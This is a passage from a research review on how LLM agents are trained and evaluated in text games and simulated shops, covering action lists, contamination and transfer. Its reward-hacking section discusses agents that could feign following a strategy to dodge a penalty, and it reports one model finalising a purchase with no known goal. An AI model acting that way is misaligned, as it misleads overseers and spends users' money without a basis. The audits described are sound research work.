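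They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning on four TALES environments. One version of the prompt had no extra information, another included the contents of "help", and a third included the admissible actions. Each result is an average over three seeds.

| Environment | Effect of admissible actions | Effect of "help" |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorldExpress | Large gain | None ("help" only repeats the task) |
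| ALFWorld | Large gain | Gain |
| TextWorld | No similar gain | Gain |
| ScienceWorld | Drop | Gain |

Cui and colleagues report that this kind of help increased success by up to 60%. They suggest two reasons why the list of commands didn't help everywhere. TextWorld and ScienceWorld allow mistakes that make a task impossible, and the list doesn't distinguish these from harmless commands. In ScienceWorld, the list can also become so long that it fills the prompt with useless entries. Training there took about 54 hours with the list and 22 without it.

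They conclude that researchers should not train agents with privileged information because the agents fail to generalise. The experiment doesn't quite show this, since it compares agents that had the same kind of help in training and testing. A more informative test would train an agent with the list and then take the list away. Chen and Chen did this with their six models, and none completed a single game. One reason was that GiGPO-7B wrote "go to coffee table 1", but the game only accepts "coffeetable 1".

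### The case for supplying a list

That spelling mistake is also the best argument for a list. An agent that knows where to go but writes the name as two words fails on a detail of ALFWorld's parser rather than on the household task. A list removes this obstacle, so the score depends more on choosing the right action.

The list of commands also makes up for the short history in the usual setup. ALFWorld names all the receptacles in its first observation, which drops out of the prompt after a few steps, but the "go to" commands on the list keep those names available. Without these commands, an agent with two steps of history would soon have to search the room with no full record of its receptacles.

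Small models rarely succeed before training even with the list, so reinforcement learning might hardly work for them without it. Researchers comparing two training algorithms can reasonably give both the same list. They would learn which algorithm works better on that version of the task, but not how well either agent reads room descriptions.

Many real interfaces also show people the available actions, as WebShop does with its buttons. Chen and Chen accept that relying on a list of actions may be harmless if the agent will have the same list when people use it.

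A compromise is to explain the command format without revealing the state. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses ALFWorld and ScienceWorld prompts with and without the list. The prompt without it contains general patterns, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", which show the agent how to phrase a command but don't reveal that there is a bowl in cabinet 4. If a study supplies the full list, Chen and Chen recommend reporting the score of a simple script and the result of an altered test alongside the success rate.

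### Acting without knowing the task

An agent can also ignore the task itself. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from the middle of episodes and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the rest of the prompt the same, except for adding that the model could ask the user a question. The table shows how often five models took an action anyway.

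| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

Some of these actions are defensible. Opening a drawer may help with many tasks, and an agent that has just picked up a mug and walked to a closed cabinet can reasonably guess the next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the situation suggested a next step, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

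Acting without a stated goal is harder to excuse in WebShop, because a purchase is final. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, but it had already selected grey for some curtains. It inferred that grey must have been a requirement, because otherwise it would not have clicked on it, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing goal in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions. GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues used as a judge, classified all 920 as depending on details the model did not have.

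They then looked at how this develops during training. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded episodes and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. Attention to the task description generally fell, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, so they also ran a behavioural test. They replaced the task with another for which the recorded action was wrong and counted how often the model chose that action anyway. In most settings, models did so more often as training progressed.

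In one ALFWorld example, the new task was to put two phones in a safe. The model was holding a phone in front of a drawer. It restated the new task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer, as in the recorded episode.

This result is compatible with LOOKOUT, where agents ignored parts of their observations, though the two may seem to conflict. We would expect both from agents that have learned sequences of actions. Such an agent uses the details it needs to track its place in the sequence and ignores the rest, which can include a changed task or an unexpected failure. This rarely lowers its score on a fixed benchmark, because the task and the situation always match.

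To correct this, Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when the recorded response becomes too easy to predict under a similar but different task, compared with the model's starting point. For Qwen3-8B, average success over three training runs on kinds of task or product left out of training rose from 54.9% to 59.4% on ALFWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3% on ScienceWorld and from 47.3% to 51.0% on WebShop. These modest gains suggest that neglecting the task lowers success somewhat even when the test isn't deliberately altered. Most of the experiments involve imitation learning, but the one model trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B, showed the same decline in attention and the same tendency to repeat the recorded action.

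### Reasoning that ignores the input

Training can also turn an agent's written reasoning into boilerplate. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. An invented example is a shopping agent that writes a slight variation of "I should compare the products and choose the best match" at every step.

Researchers often monitor training with entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, but varied wording can hide this problem. If *X* is the input and *Z* the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

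*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*).

The last term measures how much responses to the same input vary. The mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Z*), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Under template collapse, the last term stays high while the mutual information falls towards zero.

Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate this dependence with a matching test. They calculate the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its input, it should be most probable after its own prompt. With 64 prompts, boilerplate would match the right one by chance only about 1.6% of the time. In their training runs, this measure dropped before the success rate did. Across runs, its correlation with final performance was 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy. That correlation is moderate, so the test is useful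 as a warning but can't replace the success rate.

They trace the problem to groups of attempts that all earn similar rewards. Like GRPO groups that only fail, these groups give the model little to learn from. Other parts of the update, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model, still apply, but they don't depend on the particular task. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they trained one agent on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards and another on the quarter with the least. The first solved 21.1% of puzzles and the second 11.0%. They therefore propose leaving out prompts with little variation in reward, which raised average results for most of the algorithms and model sizes they tried.

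The study includes WebShop, but its main comparisons use Sokoban, mathematics problems and a simple navigation game, so it is less certain how much template collapse affects the household and shopping agents described here. Boilerplate reasoning also does not prove that an agent ignores its input when it acts, because a model can write the same sentence every time and still click on the right product.

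### An audit for reward hacking

ALFWorld's reward leaves little room for reward hacking, since the simulator checks the outcome directly, such as whether a mug is clean and in the right place. The risk grows when researchers add other rewards. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to write a strategy at the start of each episode and then follow it. The same model later reviews the episode and marks steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task, and training penalises those steps. An agent could learn to avoid the penalty by taking steps that appear to follow the strategy but make no progress on the task.

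To check for this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 examine 200 episodes from ALFWorld and 200 from WebShop. It classified three ALFWorld episodes and six WebShop episodes as suspected deception, and none as confirmed. Zero confirmed cases in 200 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the result depends on one model's judgement. Still, the audit is some evidence that this extra reward did not cause widespread pretence.

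The same audit would probably not detect a shortcut. Patrol's episodes look like competent housework, with a sensible search, the right steps in the right order, and a completed task. A judge who reads only the transcript cannot tell whether the agent found the bowl in the observation or in the list of admissible actions.

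## Contamination: what the model learned before it played

The script that solved ALFWorld exploited regularities in where the benchmark places objects. A language model may have another advantage, having already read about the test tasks or their solutions. This is called contamination, and it usually comes from web text in the pretraining data. A contaminated score still shows that the agent finished the task, but it may not show that the agent could have worked out how on its own.

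### Four kinds of prior knowledge

Benchmark designers want to reward some prior knowledge, such as knowing that a fridge cools things. One way to distinguish this knowledge from contamination is to ask whether it would still help in a newly written game.

| What the model brings | Example | Would it help in a new game? |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered solution | *Zork* has a trap door under the living-room rug | No |
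| Knowledge of format and templates | ALFWorld expects "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" | Only in the same environment |
| Test-like episodes in its fine-tuning data | Recorded ALFWorld games | It depends on what the model learned from them |
| Common sense | People keep mugs in cabinets | Yes, in most kitchens |

In ALFWorld, common sense, knowledge of the simulator and memorised solutions can shade into one another. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes finding the likely locations of household items as a key challenge in ALFWorld, and so considers the benchmark well suited to testing pretrained common sense. A model that looks for a mug in the cabinets is therefore using knowledge that the benchmark is meant to reward. A model that has learned which receptacles ALFWorld's placement rules allow for an egg has knowledge of the simulator, and one that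 has learned that the mug in a particular test game is in cabinet 4 has memorised a solution.

The trap door under the rug in *Zork* is specific to that game, but it is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it learned about the door before playing, because a curious player would also move the rug and find it. An agent that goes straight to the living room and moves the rug before examining anything else was probably trained on text about the game.

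Genre knowledge is another borderline case. Côté and colleagues note that knowing the clichés of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories helps in *Anchorhead*. A well-read human player has the same advantage, so this knowledge seems closer to common sense than to contamination, as long as the model doesn't also know the game's plot.

Recorded episodes can teach a model anything from the command format to a complete solution. *QLASS* (2025) and *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) both fine-tune models on recorded episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop before testing them on those benchmarks. They disclose this, so readers can account for it when interpreting the scores. Readers could misinterpret a score if similar recordings entered a company's general training data and a later paper described the model as untrained on ALFWorld.

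### Remembered walkthroughs in Jericho

Jericho's games are especially at risk of contamination because players have been writing about many of them for decades. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) notes that Jericho also provides walkthroughs for its supported games.

Cui and colleagues found traces of this knowledge in two models' reasoning. While playing *Zork I*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that its sword was glowing and suspected "something from Zork lore (like a grue)". The game had not mentioned a grue, which, according to *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* (2020), is the monster that kills players who explore the cellar in the dark. Claude also reasoned that its lantern should protect it.

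The model's training data evidently included text about *Zork*, but the model still scored poorly. In a 1,000-step run with reasoning switched on, it earned 15.3% of the points, while a walkthrough earns 29.1% in the first 100 steps.

On the first step of *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the line "I know the classic walkthrough." A model's description of its recall can be wrong, but the score supports this one. With 500 steps, GPT-6 Astra averaged 85.7% of the points, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned all of them in each of its five runs.

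The two models did much worse on some other well-known games. The table shows the percentage of points they earned in 500 steps.

| Game | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 85.7 | 100 |
| *Adventure* | 89.1 | 99.6 |
| *Zork III* | 100 | 91.4 |
| *Zork II* | 56.9 | 41.0 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 39.5 | 27.5 |
| *Spellbreaker* | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| *Sorcerer* | 10.0 | 11.0 |

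Infocom published all of these games commercially except *Adventure*, so fame and thorough documentation do not guarantee a high score. The scores alone can't show whether the models remember *Sorcerer* less well than *Zork I* or have more trouble carrying out what they remember of it.

Cui and colleagues think that GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models more in how it recovers from setbacks than in what it knows. Earlier models started a remembered sequence of commands, then fell into unproductive loops after a death, a reset or an unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra returns to the sequence and completes it.

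This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. In its first 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra repeated rejected commands or referred to absent objects 7.1 times per Jericho game, compared with 7.7 to 11.6 times for the ten models that lead the full TALES ranking. The improvement is small, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 8.2, falls within the range of those ten. A more complete memory of the walkthrough would also make recovery easier. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give an older and a newer model the same written walkthrough, interrupt both at the same point and compare how well they recover.

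### Two studies of models that played *Zork* badly

In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), Tsai, Zhou and colleagues examined what ChatGPT knew about *Zork I*. ChatGPT could name the publisher and describe the treasure hunt, but it added an evil wizard who is not in the game. When they asked for a walkthrough, it invented one. For example, its player found a brass lantern on a second visit to the mailbox in front of the house, although the game puts the lantern in the living room.

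They then gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where various moves would lead. It answered 75.0% of the questions correctly when the move was a single step from the walkthrough, 29.1% when the question reversed such a step, and 10.0% when it reversed a two-step route. Tsai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had memorised parts of the text without forming a map. The reversed questions are somewhat unfair, because going back through a passage in *Zork* does not always return the player to the previous location. But ChatGPT also got half of the questions wrong for two-step routes that the walkthrough had covered.

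They also asked ChatGPT at each of the 70 steps what the player should try to achieve next. It gave a sensible goal only 17 times, and more often just named the next action. For example, it proposed climbing a cliff immediately after coming down it.

*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested newer chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on *Zork I* in 40 runs of up to 500 moves. On average they earned less than 10% of the points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 out of 350. Neither detailed instructions from the game's manual nor extended reasoning made a difference.

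Gerrits acknowledges that the models may have seen walkthroughs in training but takes their low scores as a sign of little or no contamination. That inference is weak, because a model can know a lot about a game and still play it badly. In a maze, Claude wrote in its reasoning that "the maze in Zork I has a specific solution", then proposed dropping objects to mark its path. Gerrits finds this contradictory, but a model may well remember that a solution exists without remembering the solution. Dropping objects is also a sensible way to tell apart rooms with identical descriptions, but in one run Claude chose the wrong object, dropping its lantern and later walking into a dark area without a light.

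Gerrits also suggests that larger models or more training data would probably not overcome these limitations. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was finishing *Zork I* with a perfect score. The two studies are not directly comparable, since a death ended the run in Gerrits's experiment. The newer model may also have been following a remembered walkthrough, so its score does not show how well it would solve an unfamiliar game of the same difficulty.

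### Why knowing a solution is not enough

A walkthrough is a list of commands, each of which depends on the earlier ones having worked. In *Zork*, some events depend on chance. If a fight with a troll takes three blows instead of the two on the list, the next command comes too early. To continue, the player has to notice what has changed, deal with it and find their place in the list again. This requires keeping track of the game, which is much of what an adventure game is supposed to test.

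In one of Gerrits's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 knew that it had to put treasures in the trophy case but still failed. It dropped its painting and bag to be light enough to climb a chimney, so it reached the case with no treasures. It then went down through the trap door to fetch them, although the door had already shut behind it once, and the door shut again.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of outside knowledge more directly by having models play 25 Infocom games with and without the official hint booklets in the prompt. The hints are often cryptic and stop short of a walkthrough. Models could return to any earlier point in a game, and their progress was the share of essential checkpoints they reached within 500 steps.

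With the hints, GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8% to 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 33.9% to 68.0%. Such large gains suggest that these models could not readily recall the solutions from pretraining. Even with the hints, most models failed to finish most of the games. They sometimes acted as if they had picked up an item when they had not. In *Wishbringer*, most could not get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse directions that were still in the prompt.

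*BALROG* describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model knows something about a game but fails to act on it. When asked, GPT-4o correctly said that eating rotten food in the dungeon game *NetHack* is very dangerous, but it often died from eating it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model never saw the game in training. A high score on a well-documented game shows that the agent can carry out a long plan, but not that it devised the plan.

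### How exposed each environment is

| Environment | What is public | What a model could most easily have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Jericho | Fixed games and their walkthroughs | Solutions |
| ALFWorld | All training and test games, and widely copied demonstrations | Command format, routines and placement rules |
| ScienceWorld | The simulator and all 7,207 variations | Command format and experimental procedures |
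| WebShop | Product pages and all 12,087 requests | Product details and the site's layout |
| TextWorld | The generator and some standard sets of games | Command format and cooking rules |

ALFWorld's format is probably familiar to most current models, because papers and code repositories have for years reproduced the worked examples that ReAct published in 2022. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) still copies them word for word into its agent's prompt. A model that has seen them doesn't have to learn during play that "coffeetable" is one word. This may help explain why strong models need no list of admissible actions, but it can't fully explain their success, since they still have to find the objects.

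Memorised solutions probably matter less in ALFWorld than in *Zork*. A typical solution has only a handful of steps, and Chen and Chen's Patrol script completed every unseen game without any record of them. A model that had memorised an object's location would save a few steps of searching, but the benchmark does not reward shorter episodes.

ScienceWorld's test variations are just as accessible. *World Potential Model* (2026) notes that the environment has a built-in function for retrieving them. A model can't recall whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, but it could still remember the procedure for finding out.

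A model may have read many of WebShop's Amazon listings in pretraining, but this probably gives it little advantage, because the agent can read the listings during the task. Remembering which product matches a request would help more. Wang, Li and colleagues keep the 500 test requests out of their training and use all 11,587 others, including the 1,000 in WebShop's development set. However, they can't control what the model read before they obtained it.

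TextWorld can generate new games, but researchers often reuse published ones to compare results. The ten TextWorld games in TALES come from the test set of a past competition, and anyone can download them.

Benchmark results can also become training data. Cui and colleagues have released 47,022 transcripts of models playing these environments. For games with restrictive licences, they publish only the commands, random seeds and scores, but a list of successful commands can still serve as a walkthrough.

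Contamination matters less when a paper compares two training methods that start from the same model, because whatever the model already knew is available to both. It is a bigger problem when a paper compares different models or treats a score as a measure of general ability.

### Tests for contamination

A short literature search found no direct contamination test for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or WebShop, although it could have missed one in a paper on fine-tuning. Work on other tasks shows three ways to run such a test.

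The simplest test for contamination is to ask the model about the game. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked models one to three questions about each of five adventure games, and people compared the answers with walkthroughs. This method can reveal knowledge that the model fails to use in play, but it can miss knowledge that the model recalls only when it sees a familiar scene.

Researchers can also ask a model to reproduce a game's material. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) asked models to order shuffled images from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and checked whether they reproduced fan transcripts of *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom adventure game. A few models ordered the images moderately well, but the ordering scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models played. Some knowledge of a game may therefore have little effect on the benchmark result.

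An overlap test compares texts directly. *Agent2World* (2025), which uses web searches to help write simulated worlds, looked for ten-token sequences that appeared in both the retrieved pages and the correct solution. It found none in 50 tasks. Applying this test to pretraining would require the training text, which companies rarely share.

Overlap would also be hard to interpret in ALFWorld because its text is built from templates. A ten-word passage such as "You arrive at cabinet 4. The cabinet 4 is closed." could match a transcript of an unrelated game. A better test would show a model the opening of a test game and ask where the target is. The model could use common sense to guess that a bowl is in a cabinet, but not which cabinet, because the numbers are arbitrary. If there are six cabinets and the model picks the right one much more often than one time in six across many such games,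 it has probably memorised the games.

### New games and altered games

Newly written games are the most direct remedy for contamination. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, a blog post by derekjames, describes a ten-room adventure written from scratch as a personal benchmark. The player must collect three keys and work out how a crank turns a rotating room. According to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete it with the author's harness, which makes the agent record hypotheses and keep a map of causes and effects. Claude Fable 5 had worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the game.

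The result is good evidence that a current model can solve an unfamiliar adventure, at least a small one with a helpful harness. But the author had changed the harness the night before the successful run and had been posting about the game since April 2026. Those posts may be in later models' training data.

Cui and colleagues expect the same to happen to any game, because an obscure game stops being obscure once its transcripts are online. They tried GPT-6 Astra on *Break-In*, a less documented adventure in which a cockerel guards a chicken coop. In its reasoning, the model connected a red hat with a cockerel's comb. It later put on the hat, and the cockerel let it in. This looks like real puzzle-solving, though it is one puzzle in one run. For the longer term, they propose creating games only when the test begins, perhaps with one model writing, another playing and a person in between.

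BALROG uses environments that generate their games procedurally, so a model is unlikely to see the same game twice, though it may still know the generator's format and rules.

Altering existing games is a compromise. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) creates ALFWorld variants that move the target objects or change what an agent has to do before it can use something, for example by starting a container closed instead of open. Moving the objects makes memorised locations useless, but if the new locations are random, it also makes common sense less useful. A lower score would not show whether the agent had relied on memory or common sense.

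Renaming objects has a similar difficulty. In a household benchmark based on ALFRED, *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) replaced 32 object names in the environment's replies with synonyms. A ReAct agent's goal-condition rate fell from 55.3% to 30.0%. The rate for WorldMind, the paper's own method, which stores lessons from earlier experience, fell from 63.0% to 46.7%. But the simulator still required the original names in commands, so an agent that used a synonym it had read could fail even if it had memorised nothing. For a contamination test, researchers should rename the objects in both replies and commands.

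### A worked case: official and fan-made *Pokémon* games

Another remedy is to compare famous games with obscure ones of the same type. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with *Pokémon* games, in which the player explores a world and trains creatures to fight. It compares the official *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Crystal*, which players have documented in great detail, with *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*, which are fan-made and have new regions and rules. These games are visual, but the method would work equally well for text games.

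In the first test, models explained how to progress through each game. Their answers were nearly perfect for the official titles but less than 30% correct for the fan-made ones, which have little documentation. GPT-5 even stated that a player can enter one city by buying a drink from a rooftop vending machine and giving it to thirsty guards, which a new player would have to discover.

The same agent, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, then played the games. On the first frame of *Pokémon Red*, it planned to trigger a meeting with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 cycles of planning and acting, it had obtained its first Pokémon, won a battle, reached the next city and collected a parcel for the professor. It got stuck only when it forgot that it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another. In *Pokémon Brown*, it wandered around the starting town and never got its first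 Pokémon. There was the same contrast between *Crystal* and *Prism*.

The questions and the play together are stronger evidence of contamination than either alone. The questions show that the models have learned more about the official games, and the agent's early plan shows it using that knowledge. But the games are not perfectly matched. In *Pokémon Brown*, the player gets the first Pokémon from a professor in the neighbouring town, not in the starting town as in *Red*, so an agent relying on what it learned about *Red* will look in the wrong place. Some of the gap may therefore come from being misled by *Red*, as well as from having learned less about *Brown*. A text version of this comparison would need new games that match Jericho's in length and difficulty. Several people who had never seen either set could play both to check the match.

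## Transfer to other environments, embodied tasks and live websites

Even an agent that has never read a walkthrough may learn habits that work only in its training environment. Transfer is the effect of training in one environment on performance in another setting, which may be new tasks in the same environment, a different text environment, or whatever the training environment imitates, such as a real shop. An agent can do well on new tasks in the same environment and badly in the other two settings.

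### New tasks in the same environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA, TextCraft and BabyAI. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game *Minecraft*, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid, following instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, then averaged the results of eight attempts at each test task, with at most 20 steps per attempt.

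The first experiment divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. When that model trained only on easy WebShop requests, its result on hard requests rose from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 when it trained on hard requests. In ALFWorld, the smaller model's result on all test tasks rose from 13.2 to 85.1 after training on easy tasks and to 93.8 after training on hard ones.

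So training carries over well to new tasks in the same environment, as the high success rates in ALFWorld's unseen rooms also suggest. This is the least demanding kind of transfer, because easy and hard tasks share the same commands, replies and page layouts. Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. They say this works best in most cases, but in their results it gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

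### From one text environment to another

Xi and colleagues then tested each agent in the four environments where it had not trained. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, rounded to one decimal place. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so the figures in those columns are probably average rewards, not success rates.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
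|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the larger model's results in 15 of 20 cases outside the training environment, and the smaller model's in 13 of 20. But these gains were small. The larger model improved by an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. Training on WebShop raised its results in other environments by an average of 4.8 points, and training on ALFWorld by 3.1.

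The largest gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, may come from learning to write good queries, which both environments reward. In the example Xi and colleagues give, the untrained model pastes the whole request into the search bar and then picks an item from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right product.

Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, cutting the larger model's WebShop result from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, unlike the other four environments in this study. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could not produce valid actions without it, which would support Cui and colleagues' warning against training with privileged information. But dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model had the same list in training and its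 WebShop result rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Still, the larger model's drop does not look like a single unlucky run, because adding BabyAI training to agents already trained on TextCraft or ALFWorld also lowered their WebShop results, by 15 and 9 points respectively.

ALFWorld was one of the hardest environments to transfer to, which Xi and colleagues attribute partly to its uninformative "Nothing happens" message. Training on WebShop lowered the larger model's ALFWorld score from 26.56 to 24.13 but raised the smaller model's from 13.19 to 23.06. The study doesn't report variation across training runs, so differences of two or three points on a few hundred tasks are weak evidence.

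### Training on one environment after another

Xi and colleagues tested whether training in a second environment erases what an agent learned in the first, which would prevent researchers from building a general agent in stages. They trained the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The second stage lowered the score in the first environment by only two points on average. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, compared with 86.50 before the TextCraft training. The largest loss was nine points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

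They also report that the agents learned the second environment at least as well as agents trained only on that environment, but their table doesn't support this. The two-stage agent did worse in the second environment in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average difference over all pairs was −2.3 points. The agent trained on BabyAI after ALFWorld scored 13 points lower than the one trained only on BabyAI.

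The order of training affected results in environments the agent had never seen. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 24.06 on ALFWorld, while the reverse order gave 14.06. Both scores were below the untrained model's 26.56. Xi and colleagues also trained agents on all five environments in sequence, and these agents scored about the same as one trained on a mixture of all the tasks. They tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

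### A study in which most results fell

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and tested it on the others. They ran each experiment with three seeds and averaged the last four saved versions of each agent.

The original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or ScienceWorld, so further harm there would have been undetectable. The study therefore used two better starting models. Model A had 20 reinforcement learning updates on WebShop. Model B learned by imitation from expert demonstrations in ScienceWorld and from the model's own episodes in ALFWorld and WebShop.

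Success fell in 16 of the 18 tests outside the training environment. The table compares the two studies on the transfers that both tested and gives changes in points from each starting model.

| Starting model | WebShop training, tested on ALFWorld | ALFWorld training, tested on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (Xi and colleagues) | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Xi and colleagues) | −2.4 | +5.7 |
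| Llama, model A (Liu, Guan and colleagues) | −15.0 | −19.2 |
| Llama, model B (Liu, Guan and colleagues) | −4.9 | −7.8 |

The studies differ in model family, prompts and scoring, so the contrast could have several causes. One is probably how much training the models had already had. An untrained model can gain from any environment that teaches it to write commands in the right form and keep going until the task is done. Models A and B had already learned much of this, so they had less to gain from further training and more skill to lose. Model A's drop on WebShop is a case of forgetting, since it had just practised there. A skill learned in twenty updates may also be easier to lose than one learned through the full training that Xi and colleagues gave their agents before the second stage.

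The imitation stage's effect supports this reading, since the stage protected performance in the environments it covered and made performance in the other one more fragile. Model B's imitation stage included WebShop but not Sokoban. Sokoban training cut WebShop success by 56% in relative terms for model A, but by only 11% for model B. After WebShop training, Sokoban success rose by 2% for model A and fell by 36% for model B.

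### Longer observations and harder plans

Liu, Guan and colleagues also asked why some training environments do less damage than others. They ranked the agents trained from model B in each outside environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total means an agent kept more of its other abilities. They compared the totals with two properties of the training environments. Richness of state information is the average number of characters in what the agent reads, and planning complexity is the average length of an episode, with every failure counted as the full 50 steps.

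| Training environment | Characters | Episode length | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld's descriptions are short. Realism doesn't explain the order, because Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a home.

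Four environments are too few to establish either explanation, and Liu, Guan and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The measure of planning is also weak. ALFWorld's 42.0 counts as medium and ScienceWorld's 43.5 as high, although the two scores are almost the same. Under the failure rule, a task can also look complex simply because the model is bad at it.

A simpler explanation, that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more in their training environment, does not fully account for the results. ALFWorld training did raise success in ALFWorld by 60.6 points, while ScienceWorld training raised success in ScienceWorld by only 20.2. To test the explanation, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its gain in Sokoban reached 68.4 points. Its results elsewhere mostly slipped a little, but it still ranked above the ALFWorld and WebShop agents overall.

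They also ran an experiment to test whether the correlation between richness and transfer was causal. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the observations without changing the task, commands or rewards. For example, an ALFWorld room might gain a monitor showing a random WebShop page, or a remark that the wall is blue. If longer observations help transfer, agents trained this way should do better in other environments.

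The added text raised combined success outside the training environment for all six combinations of starting model and training environment tested. For model B, the gain was 33% after WebShop training, 7% after ALFWorld training and 6% after Sokoban training. For model A, the paper reports gains of 33% to 43%, but its own success rates give only 20% to 30%. The added text mostly reduced the drop in success that followed training, and in 14 of 15 individual tests the agent still did worse than its starting model.

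The experiment is good evidence that distracting text in training makes an agent more robust. It is weaker evidence about naturally rich environments, where much of the extra text is useful. Planning complexity was not tested this way, because changing it would have meant changing the tasks.

Written reasoning had a larger effect, but it would not have been apparent from ALFWorld scores alone. When model A trained on ALFWorld without reasoning before each command, its success rate there was slightly higher, at 77.0% compared with 73.0% with reasoning. On WebShop, however, the agent trained without reasoning succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned.

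### From ALFWorld's text to its 3D rooms

ALFWorld can test the third kind of transfer directly, because each text game imitates a task in a 3D simulator. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, in text and then ran it in the simulator without further training. An object detector turned each image into a sentence such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". The text agent chose a command, and a controller converted it into small movements, using a map that already marked every receptacle.

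| Setting | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| 3D rooms, with perfect perception and control | 37% | 26% |
| 3D rooms, with the detector and controller | 19% | 10% |

In the middle row, the agent received the true list of visible objects and jumped straight to its destination. The difference between the last two rows, 18 points in seen rooms and 16 in unseen ones, therefore comes from errors in seeing and moving. The test replaced the detector and controller together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

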